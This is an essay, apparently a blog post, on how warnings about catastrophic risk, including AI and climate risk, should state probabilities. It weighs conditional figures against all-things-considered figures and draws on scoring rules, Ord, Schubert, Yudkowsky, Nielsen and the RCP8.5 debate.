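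How often real warnings meet such a threshold is a matter of judgement. The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* compares a forecaster to someone shooting at a target that moves with every shot. A reader replied that the paradox is seldom real because most reactions are continuous, though an exception would be someone who sets out to falsify a forecast of a race time. The reader is probably right about large populations, because people become alarmed enough to act at different points and the total response changes smoothly. But a government may well have a single threshold for acting, such as the forecast at which it closes the schools.

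Even then, a forecaster who doesn't know where the trigger lies can assign probabilities to its possible values. If she thinks it equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, the probability that an announcement of p exceeds it is p. This matches the earlier smooth case, so 29.6% is again the correct figure given what she knows. An official who knew the trigger would know whether the chance after her announcement was 40% or 5%.

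*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* claims that one can always predict social events accurately, no matter how the predictions influence them. This seems to contradict the threshold case only because the paper uses a different standard of accuracy, called outcome indistinguishability. Roughly, a forecast meets this standard if a chosen set of statistical tests can't distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the forecaster's probabilities.

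A forecaster could meet a simple version of this standard by varying what she announces. Suppose she faces many similar dangers, each with the 20% trigger. She announces exactly 20% for three in every seven, and very slightly more than 20% for the other four. The first group gets no response and 40% of those dangers become disasters, while the second group gets a full response and only 5% do. Overall, disaster follows in (3 × 40% + 4 × 5%)/7 of the cases, which is 20%. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, her record looks perfect, though every forecast was badly wrong. This method requires many similar dangers, so it can't help someone who is warning about a single extinction.

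### Naming the response

A simpler solution to the threshold case is for the forecaster to announce two probabilities, 40% without a response and 5% with one. Both remain true whatever people do after hearing them.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) works out when this method succeeds. Like the 1954 papers, it defines a correct forecast as a fixed point. It illustrates the problem with a simplified COVID-19 example, in which policymakers order social distancing if a forecaster puts the chance of many infections above one half. A large outbreak always occurs without distancing and never occurs with it. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections, and a forecast of one half or less leads to many, so no single number is correct.

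If the forecaster instead gives the chance of many infections as 100% without distancing and 0% with it, policymakers choose distancing, infections stay low, and both figures are correct. Only the 0% figure is ever tested, although the 100% figure is the one that frightened policymakers into acting. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right for conditions that can arise after the announcement, and counterfactually correct if it is right for those that can't. A forecast can be observationally correct without being counterfactually correct.

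They also mention that COVID-19 forecasters in Germany and Poland used an alternative, predicting only a short time ahead, before any new measures could have much effect. This doesn't work for a warning about the next decade.

Suppose you know only which things influence which, as in a diagram with arrows. Their main theorem on the subject is that you can then be sure a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if the condition blocks every route by which the forecast could influence the outcome. When it does, the conditional chance stays the same whatever anyone announces, and the forecaster faces an ordinary problem, like the astronomer's.

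A condition can easily leave out some of the ways people respond to a forecast, and the forecast can then still change the chance it states. Suppose the forecaster gives the chance of many infections "if the government orders no distancing", and the forecast frightens people into staying at home anyway. The chance without an order then depends on how frightening the forecast was. She can fix this by adding to the condition that people carry on as before. A forecast about AI "without new regulation" has the same problem if companies read it and become more careful of their own accord.

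The theorem is about what the diagram alone guarantees. A forecast that doesn't satisfy it may still happen to have a correct version, as the 29.6% in the smooth case does. Boeken and colleagues concede that it may be hard in practice to show that a condition blocks every route.

### Why scoring doesn't reward the right answer

Forecasting tournaments try to reward honesty with a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and its outcome into points. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. But this holds only if the forecast doesn't affect whether the event occurs.

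In the smooth case, the forecaster's expected penalty for announcing p is

(p − R(p))² + R(p) × (1 − R(p)).

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and would remain even if the forecast were perfect. At a forecast of 29.6%, the first part is zero and the total is about 0.2085. A forecast of 33.8% is wrong, because it lowers the true chance to 28.2%, but the total is only about 0.2055. A forecaster who wants the best (lowest) score will therefore exaggerate slightly. The exaggeration makes the disaster rarer and so easier to predict, and this improves the score more than the loss of accuracy worsens it. A comment on the AI Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* gives the same explanation in general terms.

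Giving the figures as a pair doesn't solve this. Boeken and colleagues describe a decision-maker who wants some event to happen and must choose between two actions. The first produces the event 50% of the time and the second 25%. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action, and her expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she claims that the first action works only 20% of the time but reports the second accurately, the decision-maker takes the second, and her expected penalty falls to about 0.19. Nobody can catch the lie, because it concerns the action that wasn't taken.

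The same incentive could do damage in a warning. Suppose a disaster is 99% likely without a response and 50% likely with one. The outcome is easier to forecast if nobody responds, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would do best by persuading people that responding was useless. If the disaster is instead 40% likely without a response and 5% likely with one, the incentive happens to favour honesty, because the response also makes the outcome more predictable.

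Boeken and colleagues prove that if forecasts can influence in any way which condition comes about, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee that honest conditional forecasts score highest. The only exceptions are rules that give the same score whatever the forecaster says. They offer two remedies.

One approach is to pay the forecaster according to the outcome for the person who acts on the forecast. If the decision-maker always chooses whatever looks best on the forecast, an honest forecaster leads them to the best action and so earns the most. But many inaccurate forecasts would lead to the same action, so the scheme adds a small bonus from an ordinary scoring rule. The bonus must be too small to outweigh the difference in value between any two actions, which means whoever pays the forecaster has to know roughly how large that difference is. The forecaster then has to be accurate about the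 chosen action as well. No scoring rule of this kind can compel accuracy about the actions not chosen, so if society responds to a warning, the rule cannot compel an accurate figure for "if nothing changes".

The other remedy is to penalize forecasters only for being wrong, not for the event being hard to predict. In the smooth case this means dropping the second part of the penalty, and the forecaster then does best by stating exactly 29.6%. This remedy requires estimating the true chance from the outcomes, and Boeken and colleagues' formula for doing so needs at least two outcomes under every condition that occurs. Those can be collected for weekly infections but not for human extinction.

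### "Given a response" and "if we made a response"

For most of their paper, Boeken and colleagues assume that nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. This assumption tends to fail for warnings about catastrophe, because people respond more to severe dangers. In an earlier example, this made the chance of disaster misleadingly low in futures without a response. The effect can be strong enough to make a helpful response look harmful.

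Suppose a danger is equally likely to be high or low, and society responds in 90% of the high cases and 10% of the low ones. When the danger is high, the chance of catastrophe is 60% without a response and 30% with one. When it is low, the chances are 5% and 2%. Imagine 2,000 possible futures that follow these proportions.

| Danger | Response | Futures | Ending in doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 900 | 270 |
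| High | No | 100 | 60 |
| Low | Yes | 100 | 2 |
| Low | No | 900 | 45 |

Society responds in 1,000 of these futures, and 272 of them (about 27%) end in doom. It doesn't respond in the other 1,000, and 105 of them (10.5%) end in doom. A response at least halves the chance of doom at either level of danger. Doom is still more than twice as common in the futures with a response, because nine in ten of those futures are dangerous. Comparing the two groups therefore makes responding look harmful, just as comparing death rates in hospital and at home would make hospitals look harmful.

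If society responds in every future, whatever the danger, doom follows in 300 of the 1,000 high-danger cases and 20 of the 1,000 low-danger ones, so the chance is 16%. If society never responds, doom follows in 600 and 50 of them, and the chance is 32.5%. Responding therefore roughly halves the risk. Statisticians write the 16% as P(doom | do(response)), the chance of doom if somebody makes the response happen, to distinguish it from P(doom | response), the chance of doom given that a response happens.

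People deciding whether to act need the imposed figures, but the formula for the all-things-considered estimate uses the observed ones. Society responds in half the futures, so the estimate is the average of 27.2% and 10.5%, or 18.9%, which matches the 377 futures in the table that end in doom. The imposed figures would give about 24%, which is too high because society mostly responds when a response does the most good.

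Forecasters who answer a question such as "What is the chance of catastrophe if governments sign a treaty?" have a reason to give the observed kind of probability, because the organisers can score the answer only if governments sign, and governments are more likely to sign if the danger looks serious. A forecaster with the beliefs in the table would answer 27%, and a newspaper could report, without misquoting her, that she thinks catastrophe is more likely with a treaty than without one.

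The observed pair depends on which dangers people respond to. A forecast can change that, so the pair also loses the advantage that made conditional forecasts attractive. If a loud warning led society to respond to low dangers as readily as to high ones, the chance of doom given a response would fall from 27% to 16%, even though the response worked no better. The imposed pair, 32.5% and 16%, would stay the same.

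Forecasters can avoid the confusion by giving separate figures for each level of danger, if they can tell the levels apart, or by saying that they mean a response that somebody chooses to make. The confusion does the most harm when an audience takes the observed figures as advice. If people read "27% with a response, 10.5% without" and decided never to respond, the chance of doom would be 32.5%, about three times the 10.5% they expected.

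## The case for giving one figure, all things considered

A forecaster who gives only her all-things-considered estimate doesn't have to specify the response exactly, and her listeners can't confuse "given a response" with "if we made a response". Toby Ord led with such a figure in *The Precipice*, and others have good reason to do the same.

### What a single figure is good for

The person in the earlier example puts the chance of disaster at 40% without a response, 5% with one and 19% overall. If she sold insurance that paid £1 million if the disaster happened, she would expect to pay out £190,000 and would have to charge at least that much. If she charged £400,000, on the assumption that nobody would respond, a competitor who had taken the response into account could undercut her.

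Planners who compare dangers need the same kind of figure. Suppose a town council wants to know whether a flood or a chemical seeping into the drinking water is more likely to ruin the town. Without a response, the flood has a 30% chance of ruining it, but floods frighten people, so a response is 90% likely and would cut the chance to 2%. The chemical has only a 10% chance without a response. A response would also cut that to 2%, but it is only 10% likely because nobody can see the chemical. Overall, the flood has a 4.8% chance of ruining the town and the chemical 9.2%. A council that looked only at the business-as-usual figures would think the flood three times as dangerous as the chemical, when it is about half as dangerous.

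The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made an early version of this argument in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), which held that to combat global warming, people must first assess how likely it is. The IPCC had just published forty scenarios of future emissions without saying which were more probable, so an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall had to guess. One defence of the panel's practice, made in the comments on *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord's 2024 update of his book, is that the likelihood of a scenario depends on what governments choose, so scientists can't agree on it. That is a fair reason for a panel that reports consensus not to give probabilities, but the engineer still has to choose a height for the wall, and that choice will rest on an assumption about what governments will do.

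Somebody can also eventually check an all-things-considered estimate. A forecast of "19% by 2040" comes due in 2040 whatever people do in the meantime. A forecast of "40% if nothing changes" comes due only if nothing changes, and a forecaster whose disaster doesn't arrive can nearly always find something that did. One outcome proves little about a 19% forecast, but many outcomes can. Suppose the same person assessed a hundred dangers like this one, and all her beliefs were accurate. About nineteen would end in disaster. Her average Brier penalty would be about 0.154 if she had announced 19% each time and about 0.198 if she had announced 40%. (This assumes that her announcements don't affect the outcomes. When they do, the score can reward a slightly wrong figure.)

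The check is much weaker for the catastrophes that matter most. A reader of *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* pointed out that Ord's list can't be used to test his calibration, meaning whether the things he calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten, because it has too few events and many of them are very unlikely and too far off. The reader suggested testing him on other kinds of event and hoping the result carries over. A good record on elections and epidemics would be some reason to trust a forecaster on extinction, though it is hard to say how much.

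A single figure also leaves the speaker less room to choose a frightening assumption. The person in the first example could honestly say 50%, 40% or 22.5%, depending on what she meant by "if nothing changes". Climate researchers have argued over a real case. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, explained that people often called a scenario with very high emissions "business as usual", suggesting it is the likely outcome if society makes no concerted effort to cut emissions. According to Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, that scenario led to about 5°C of warming and assumed that coal burning would rise by 500% by 2100. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, urged people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. Their complaint was that people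 had mistaken a conditional estimate for a forecast, though the more realistic baseline they wanted would also be conditional.

A speaker who gives a single figure can still be as pessimistic as she likes about how people will respond, but her pessimism is then a claim that events can contradict.

### Schubert on sleepwalking into disaster

Forecasting how people will behave is hard, and forecasters may share a common error. The philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a 2016 post on LessWrong, that people often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster. They too often assume, he wrote, that everyone will sleepwalk into it, an error he called sleepwalk bias. His examples were Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, predictions of environmental disaster and scarce resources,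 and Y2K, the fear that computers would fail in 2000 because they stored years as two digits. He thought that most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people hadn't acted with determination and ingenuity.

Schubert suggested two main causes of overly pessimistic predictions. The first is that it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will try to stop it. The second is that people fail to distinguish a prediction, which is what the speaker would bet on, from a warning, which is what the speaker thinks will happen unless people take appropriate action. He thought speakers mix up the two, so that what they say is too pessimistic as a prediction even when it would be fair as a warning.

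Schubert thought that labelling warnings clearly, the obvious remedy, could make them less effective. People expect someone to act on a serious danger, so "if no action is taken, there will be a disaster" describes a situation they don't expect to happen. A flat prediction that disaster is likely, all things considered, is harder to dismiss. He thought this might be why people predict disasters instead of warning about them, even though such predictions prompt action that helps make them false.

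The earlier numbers show when this would work. Suppose a listener hears "40% without a response, 5% with one" and thinks a response is 95% certain. He will put the overall chance below 7%. If the speaker says 19% instead, he learns something that he couldn't have worked out, which is that she has less faith in other people than he does. But a listener who never thinks about the response will find 40% more alarming than 19%. So the single figure is more alarming only to people who already take action for granted, and Schubert offered no evidence about how many do. (Announcing a figure higher than one would bet on, in order to frighten people into acting, is a different policy, and a speaker who adopts it gives up the advantages for insurers and scorers.)

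Several readers disputed Schubert's evidence in the comments. One said that a fair test would need a representative sample of predictions and warnings, with a record of how each turned out, and that this would be hard to gather. The reader could think of averted disasters but also of unheeded warnings, including those about climate change. Another reader cited a "law" from the cartoonist Scott Adams that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming, with famine and nuclear war among his examples. Others replied that Malthus had predicted famine only if population grew without limit, which makes his claim a warning, and that the peaceful collapse of the Soviet Union had surprised everyone, so it hardly counts as a disaster people saw coming.

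Extinction makes the sampling problem worse. Nobody can remember humanity failing to prevent its own extinction, so a list of the dangers people have survived would look encouraging however large the risks had been. People also forget disasters that someone quietly prevented, which may bias their memory in the other direction. It isn't clear which effect is larger without the sample that the reader asked for.

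Another reader listed disasters that people might have expected somebody to stop. In 1914 the diplomats had more than a month to settle the crisis and failed. Hitler's generals had resolved never to fight on two fronts again, but Germany invaded the Soviet Union while still at war with Britain. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, but the crew didn't fill the lifeboats. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders felt free to be reckless because they thought the authorities had solved recessions.

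Schubert replied that he had never denied that sleepwalking happens. He claimed that people, on average, expect it more often than it occurs, so a counterexample would have to be a case in which people wrongly predicted that others would act. The 2008 crisis fits best, because the traders were relying on a response that didn't come in time.

He later added to the post a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The disaster may arrive too fast for people to react, or be hard to see coming, as in 2008 and possibly with AI as capable as people. Voters may see it coming but care more about other issues, as with climate change. Conflict may prevent people from acting together, as in 1914, or each person or group may leave the work to others. The problem may also be technically harder than it first looked. Schubert guessed that people expect about the same amount of sleepwalking in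 every case, and so sometimes underestimate it but more often overestimate it. In the formula for the all-things-considered estimate, most of these conditions lower the chance of a response, while technical difficulty raises the chance of disaster even with a response.

The asteroid threat illustrates the difference. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters. By 2020 astronomers thought they had found every near-Earth asteroid more than 10 kilometres across and about 95% of those between 1 and 10 kilometres. That was a quick response. But Ord told Wiblin and colleagues he was surprised to learn that no known deflection method would work on an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity's survival.

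### Whether people will sleepwalk into an AI disaster

Much of the disagreement about AI concerns the first two of Schubert's conditions, speed and visibility. In 2011 Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement building an AI that improves itself, with the decisive change taking weeks or hours. In 2017 he argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI, meaning no event after which everyone knows it is time to act. If he is right, the business-as-usual estimate and the all-things-considered estimate are nearly the same, because hardly anyone will respond in time.

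Matthew Barnett took the opposite view in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). He thought events had disproved "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", his name for the belief that society will ignore the danger until too late. By then President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had convened a summit on it and leading scientists had warned of extinction, while AI was still fairly harmless. Barnett expected AI to improve noticeably over years and regulation to tighten as it did. He estimated a 60 to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception by the most powerful models.

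President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so some of Barnett's evidence no longer held. Anyone who had lowered an all-things-considered estimate because of the order should then have raised it at least a little, even if the technology had not changed. Barnett also acknowledged that governments might act vigorously and still have little effect on the chance of extinction if they designed their rules badly.

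### Ord's reasons

Ord thought it would be almost irresponsible to write a book on existential risk and describe the danger only in words. A reader who hears that a risk is "serious" can't tell whether the author means one in a million, which is still high enough to justify wearing a seat belt, or something far larger.

He then had to decide which assumptions to base the number on. He thought a business-as-usual figure would mislead, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that its meaning was also unclear, because "business as usual" could mean that trends stay at their present level or that they continue on their present path. If spending on some danger has been rising by 10% a year, thirty more years of growth would make it about seventeen times what it is now, so the two readings differ greatly.

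Ord conceded that his choice has a difficulty, because he had to estimate whether people would follow his advice. He meant his book to prompt people to act, so his figure had to include the book's own influence. A self-consistent forecast must likewise account for its own effect on the outcome.

### Whether a lower figure makes people stop trying

Ord's one in six is half his business-as-usual figure because he expects people to work to reduce the danger. A reader could conclude that other people are already dealing with it and do nothing, as the traders did before 2008. In the running example, the 19% depends on a response being 60% likely. If the figure reassured people enough to make a response only 20% likely, the chance of disaster would rise to 33%.

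The climate scientist Michael Mann complained of a case like this in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020). According to Mann, Hausfather had put the warming from business as usual at about 3°C, below the usual range of 3 to 5°C. Ted Nordhaus, who founded the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank that published the estimate, then relied on it in a *Wall Street Journal* article that Mann called highly dismissive of the need for rapid cuts in emissions. This shows that people can use a lower figure to argue for doing less, but not that anyone did less as a result. The 3°C was a business-as-usual estimate, so refusing to give an all-things-considered one would not have prevented the dispute.

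High figures can also discourage people. Scientific American, reporting on Hausfather and Peters's comment, noted the concern that unreasonable scenarios could make the Paris Agreement's goals look less achievable than they are.

Schubert accepted the objection in part. He wrote that optimistic predictions can defeat themselves just as pessimistic ones can, and that it would be dangerous to let the idea of sleepwalk bias weaken efforts against existential risk when the stakes are so high and so few people work on it.

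Barnett answered that people should redirect their effort rather than stop. If governments will regulate AI anyway, campaigners can do more good by making the rules sensible than by demanding regulation. He gave the example of a 1998 American copyright law that made it a crime to break digital locks even when the copying itself was legal. He also urged people to work on problems that others might neglect, such as long-term drift in the values of AI systems.

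*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, another LessWrong post, goes further. It grants that even a 1% chance of something so bad is a lot, but argues that people whose top priority has become a hundred times less important should notice this and feel free to step back.

Stepping back from the work because the figure is low seems right if the danger has shrunk for reasons that don't depend on the person stepping back. It is a mistake if the low figure assumes that person's work will continue, and someone who hears only "1%" can't tell which is the case.

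### What a single figure leaves out

The same gap affects decisions about where to spend money. The town council estimated that, all things considered, the chemical was about twice as dangerous as the flood. But a campaign that made a response ten percentage points more likely would lower the chance of ruin by 2.8 points for the flood and only 0.8 for the chemical. If the two campaigns cost the same, the council should fund the one for the flood, even though the flood is the smaller danger. The council can't work this out from the two overall figures, because it depends on how much a response would achieve in each case.

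Voters have the same difficulty. A single figure can help them decide how much to worry about AI, but to choose between two parties they need to know how the danger would differ under each.

Defenders of the single figure can reply that a writer is free to add a second one. Ord gave an all-things-considered estimate as his main figure and a business-as-usual estimate beside it, so readers can see roughly how much he thinks the expected response will achieve. He was unsure which should be the main figure, though, and told Wiblin and colleagues that "maybe the headline figure should be one in three", because that is about how much risk people could remove if they made a serious effort.

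## The case for saying what happens if nothing changes

Ord's hesitation over his headline figure points to the main attraction of a conditional estimate, which is that the speaker has to name what might change, usually something people control. A minister who hears "40% if nobody responds, 5% if we do" learns how much a response is expected to reduce the risk. A single figure of 19% would already include a guess about what she will decide.

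A guess about what someone will do is of little use to that person. An insurer can sensibly estimate how often drivers run red lights, but a driver who says there is a 20% chance she will run the next one has misunderstood her position, since the choice is hers. Similarly, an outsider may estimate the probability that an AI company will delay a risky release, but the company's managers need to know how dangerous each choice would be.

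A conditional estimate can also stay true when people act on it, if it meets the requirement in Boeken and colleagues' theorem. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* applies this to climate scientists, who may worry that a forecast allowing for future emission cuts would reduce the fear that motivates those cuts. If they publish one estimate for no response and another for a strong response, they can be frank about the danger without exaggerating what they expect. The post suggests that this worry explains why scientists sound more alarming in popular media than in their papers, but offers no data.

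Conditional figures also help show what experts disagree about. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting system, warns that a single unconditional forecast "can hide disagreement and create false certainty". A thought experiment in *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) shows how this can happen. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. He thinks the best sceptical reply accepts the danger but holds that people will prevent the attack by controlling the equipment that makes genetic material, screening orders for viral sequences and using the police and intelligence agencies. A sceptic might instead reply that the virus is biologically impossible, or that nobody really wants to end the world.

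Nielsen agrees that this has mostly worked in the past and expects it to work for a while with AI, but he doubts that institutions can adapt fast enough if the technology improves in leaps. So he and the sceptic could agree about the virus and disagree only about institutions, and a reader couldn't tell this from their overall figures.

### Yudkowsky and Nielsen against p(doom)

Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom), though people sometimes credit him with inventing it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post, reproduces a thread in which he recalls spending two decades telling people at parties to stop exchanging made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI. He wrote that they had just begun to listen when they started exchanging p(doom) estimates instead.

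He made five objections. The first was that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the chance of doom given what people do. He also said that people who give the same number may have very different ideas of how things work, that forcing a rough intuition into a number may distort it, and that most people have no training in estimating probabilities. Finally, he thought the number worked socially like a star sign.

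Only the first of these objections favours a conditional figure. The others apply just as well to "40% if nobody responds", which can hide different reasons, comes from the same untrained intuition and could become a badge of identity. Yudkowsky therefore suggested asking people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, rather than for a better probability.

If one person answers the question with "nothing" and another with "a worldwide halt to AI development", they have learned more about each other than they would from "5%" and "50%". But readers of the post found the question unclear. One asked whose policy it meant, since the United Nations, American regulators and the heads of the leading laboratories can do very different things. Another said that a policy makes extinction less likely without ruling it out, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted the risk at 50%, 10%, 1%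 or zero. Once he names a level, the answer is a conditional probability again, such as "below 10% if governments sign this treaty".

Someone else suggested that Yudkowsky had started the fashion himself with an essay that discussed humanity's chances in log-odds, a scale on which doubling the odds counts as the same amount of progress however low they start. He replied that the essay was about fighting to change the odds and was never meant to give an absolute number.

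In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen called the "probability of doom" a "badly misleading" concept, because people can make choices that render doom almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. The phrase began to frustrate him when he kept hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, ignoring that their own choices could change the outcome. He called it a "conceptual hazard", an idea that can lead people into mistakes merely because they think with it. He thought its main use was as marketing, since a high or low number from a respected person makes others stop and consider why.

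A probability doesn't imply that the outcome is fixed. Someone who says 19% may believe, like the person in the running example, that nearly everything depends on what people do. Nielsen's evidence is also only what he heard in conversation. But the people he heard were in the position of the driver at the red light, and an overall figure is a poor guide for them even when it is correct.

He took the argument further in *Which Future?* (2026), criticising the "techno-determinist view" that inventions arrive almost inevitably, and sometimes even on schedule. He argued that most possible technologies will never be invented, so the ideas and institutions that guide research affect which dangers people will face. This is a problem for some conditional estimates too. Ord's one in ten for unaligned AI assumes an even chance that advanced AI arrives this century. Whether anyone builds it is also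 a human decision, though the estimate can sound like a weather forecast.

### The "if" in a book title

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional on that decision. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the chance that AI kills everyone about equals the chance that somebody builds superintelligence. A reader who agrees with them and thinks governments have a 30% chance of preventing that should put the risk at about 70%. Another reader who agrees completely but thinks a ban is almost certain to work could put it at 5%.

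*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, says that humanity "has the option of just not building superintelligence" and that "what happens next is up to us". It expresses the hope that the book might set off reactions that put the world on a better path. It also describes a reader who thinks that, now that people have been warned, things may turn out fine without his help. Such a reader has turned the book's conditional claim into an all-things-considered estimate and used it as an excuse not to act.

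The "anyone" in the title apparently means anyone building superintelligence in something like present conditions. In the same piece they imagine an international coalition that monitors AI tightly and works sincerely on alignment, and they allow that people there might learn from a near miss. They argue that today's developers are more like alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without realising that mercury is the poison.

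Some reviewers dropped the "if" in the book's title. One described Yudkowsky's prediction as above 99% and compared it with the 5% median from a survey of AI researchers that didn't assume anyone builds superintelligence. If Yudkowsky expects nobody to stop the work, he may be nearly as pessimistic overall, but the title doesn't commit him to that. In an online argument over a different critic's posts, someone protested that the book makes a point of denying, about four times, that doom is inevitable.

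Another reviewer put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, and contrasted this with the authors' near certainty of extinction. The reviewer left out the condition that someone builds superintelligence, but this explains only a little of the gap. Someone who fully accepted the title's claim would give 2.6% only if they were almost certain that nobody will build superintelligence, so the reviewer must mostly disagree with the authors about the danger itself. These few cases can't show how often readers miss the condition, and experiments on wording are better evidence.

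### How a climate baseline aged

Climate scientists have argued longer and more publicly about a condition of this kind. Every few years, modelling groups run coordinated simulations of the future climate using shared assumptions about emissions (Hausfather 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). RCP8.5, the pathway with about 5°C of warming, comes from one such set of assumptions. According to *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, the researchers who began designing this set in 2007 wanted a few pathways that covered 99% of the published scenarios, and left the social and economic story behind each one for later. RCP8.5 was the top of that range, not a forecast of what happens if nothing changes.

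Many researchers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", but they meant very different things by it. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a study of policy in South Korea, describes it as what happens if current emissions continue. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a study of coral reefs, describes it as a future without efforts to reduce emissions. According to Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, fossil fuels release 7,380 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 in the updated version of the pathway. That is over 90 billion tonnes a year, more than twice the present rate, so emissions would fall far short of the pathway if they stayed at their current level.

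Like Mann, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt answered the objection that Hausfather and Peters raised to this label in January 2020. In *BAU wow wow* (2020), he wrote that he was happy to drop the term "business-as-usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but that this was "just not very substantive". The name did matter in the Korean study, however, because it supplied the condition.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy made the main defence of RCP8.5 in August 2020, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that the pathway's total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the real total, that it was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and that its emissions in 2100 were still "highly plausible". They concluded that if RCP8.5 didn't exist, "we'd have to create it", according to the press release *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing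 climate risk* (2020).

The match since 2005 is weaker evidence than it seems. The press release also includes an estimate that pandemic restrictions lasting to the end of 2020 would cut the running total by less than 1%. A total that hardly changes when much of the world economy closes is a poor guide to where emissions are heading. When critics applied the same method to a newer family of scenarios, two with lower emissions fitted the near-term totals much better than the updated RCP8.5. The mid-century claim was more substantial because it depended on energy forecasts and governments' stated plans, but these were also the things most likely to change.

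In April 2026 Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues published the scenarios for the next round of simulations, none of them as high as RCP8.5. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes them as saying that such emissions had "become implausible" because of the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. Pielke, who has long criticised researchers' reliance on the high scenarios, put fossil emissions to 2100 at 3,438 billion tonnes in the final version of the new highest scenario, less than half the RCP8.5 figure, and at 2,528 billion in the "Medium" scenario.

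The reasons van Vuuren and colleagues gave for RCP8.5 becoming implausible have different consequences for anyone who had warned about it as "business as usual". If new climate policies made it implausible, the warning may still have been correct, because it described only what would happen without them. Cheap solar and wind power would reduce emissions even if governments did nothing more, so a "no policy" figure ought to come down as well. (Policy and price are hard to separate, since subsidies helped to make renewables cheap.) Pielke rejects both explanations, though he left his argument for later. If he is right, the pathway was probably never a reasonable baseline, and people who used it as one were exaggerating all along. According to Pielke, two senior American scientists still thought in 2021 that it was "100% accurate" to describe RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual path with no climate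 policies.

RealClimate regards the change as a routine update. Baselines without any climate policy made sense at first, but governments have since acted, so those baselines no longer represent business as usual. Ranges based on current policies, current aspirations and possible backsliding are perhaps more useful. In line with this, the new Medium scenario assumes that governments continue their 2025 policies with the same effort. Its designers caution against treating it as the most likely outcome.

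### What goes wrong with "if nothing changes"

A baseline can become a scenario that hardly anybody expects, as happened in the climate case. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* compared the updated RCP8.5 with a large set of probabilistic projections and found that the chance of emissions exceeding it in 2100 was well below 1%. This makes a claim about a world without climate policy a poor guide to what further policy can achieve, though it doesn't refute the claim.

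The Korean study, for instance, measured the value of climate policy by comparing damage under RCP8.5, with 4.8°C of warming, and under a lower pathway with 2.8°C. The United Nations Environment Programme's 2025 projection for policies already in force is also 2.8°C. If that projection is about right, governments that used the study to decide on their next step would be crediting it with two degrees of cooling that earlier steps and cheaper energy had already delivered. (The figures may not count warming from the same starting date, so the match is approximate.)

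Estimates of AI risk can become outdated in the same way. The LessWrong post on p(doom) recommends separating the risk if people build superintelligence soon "under present conditions using present techniques" from the all-things-considered risk, because how hard the problem is and how competently people will handle it are different questions. A reader objected that the methods will have changed by the time anyone builds superintelligence, so the first figure could drastically overestimate the danger. The reader also predicted that others would quote this figure as the speaker's view of where the world is heading, although for some people the two numbers are extremely different.

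The conditions attached to projections do get lost, and politics can make this worse. On 16 May 2026 President Trump wrote that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted that its own projections, RCP8.5, were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", and several news outlets repeated the claim. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026), which Hausfather co-wrote, reports that the IPCC doesn't develop or control the scenarios and has published nothing that calls any of them wrong. One of the researchers behind the new set of scenarios told Carbon Brief that the world was still heading for 2.5 to 3°C of warming. Trump's post ignored the conditions and so treated a path that policy had helped to avoid as a failed prediction. Some scientists had made this mistake easier by calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" without saying which policies they meant.

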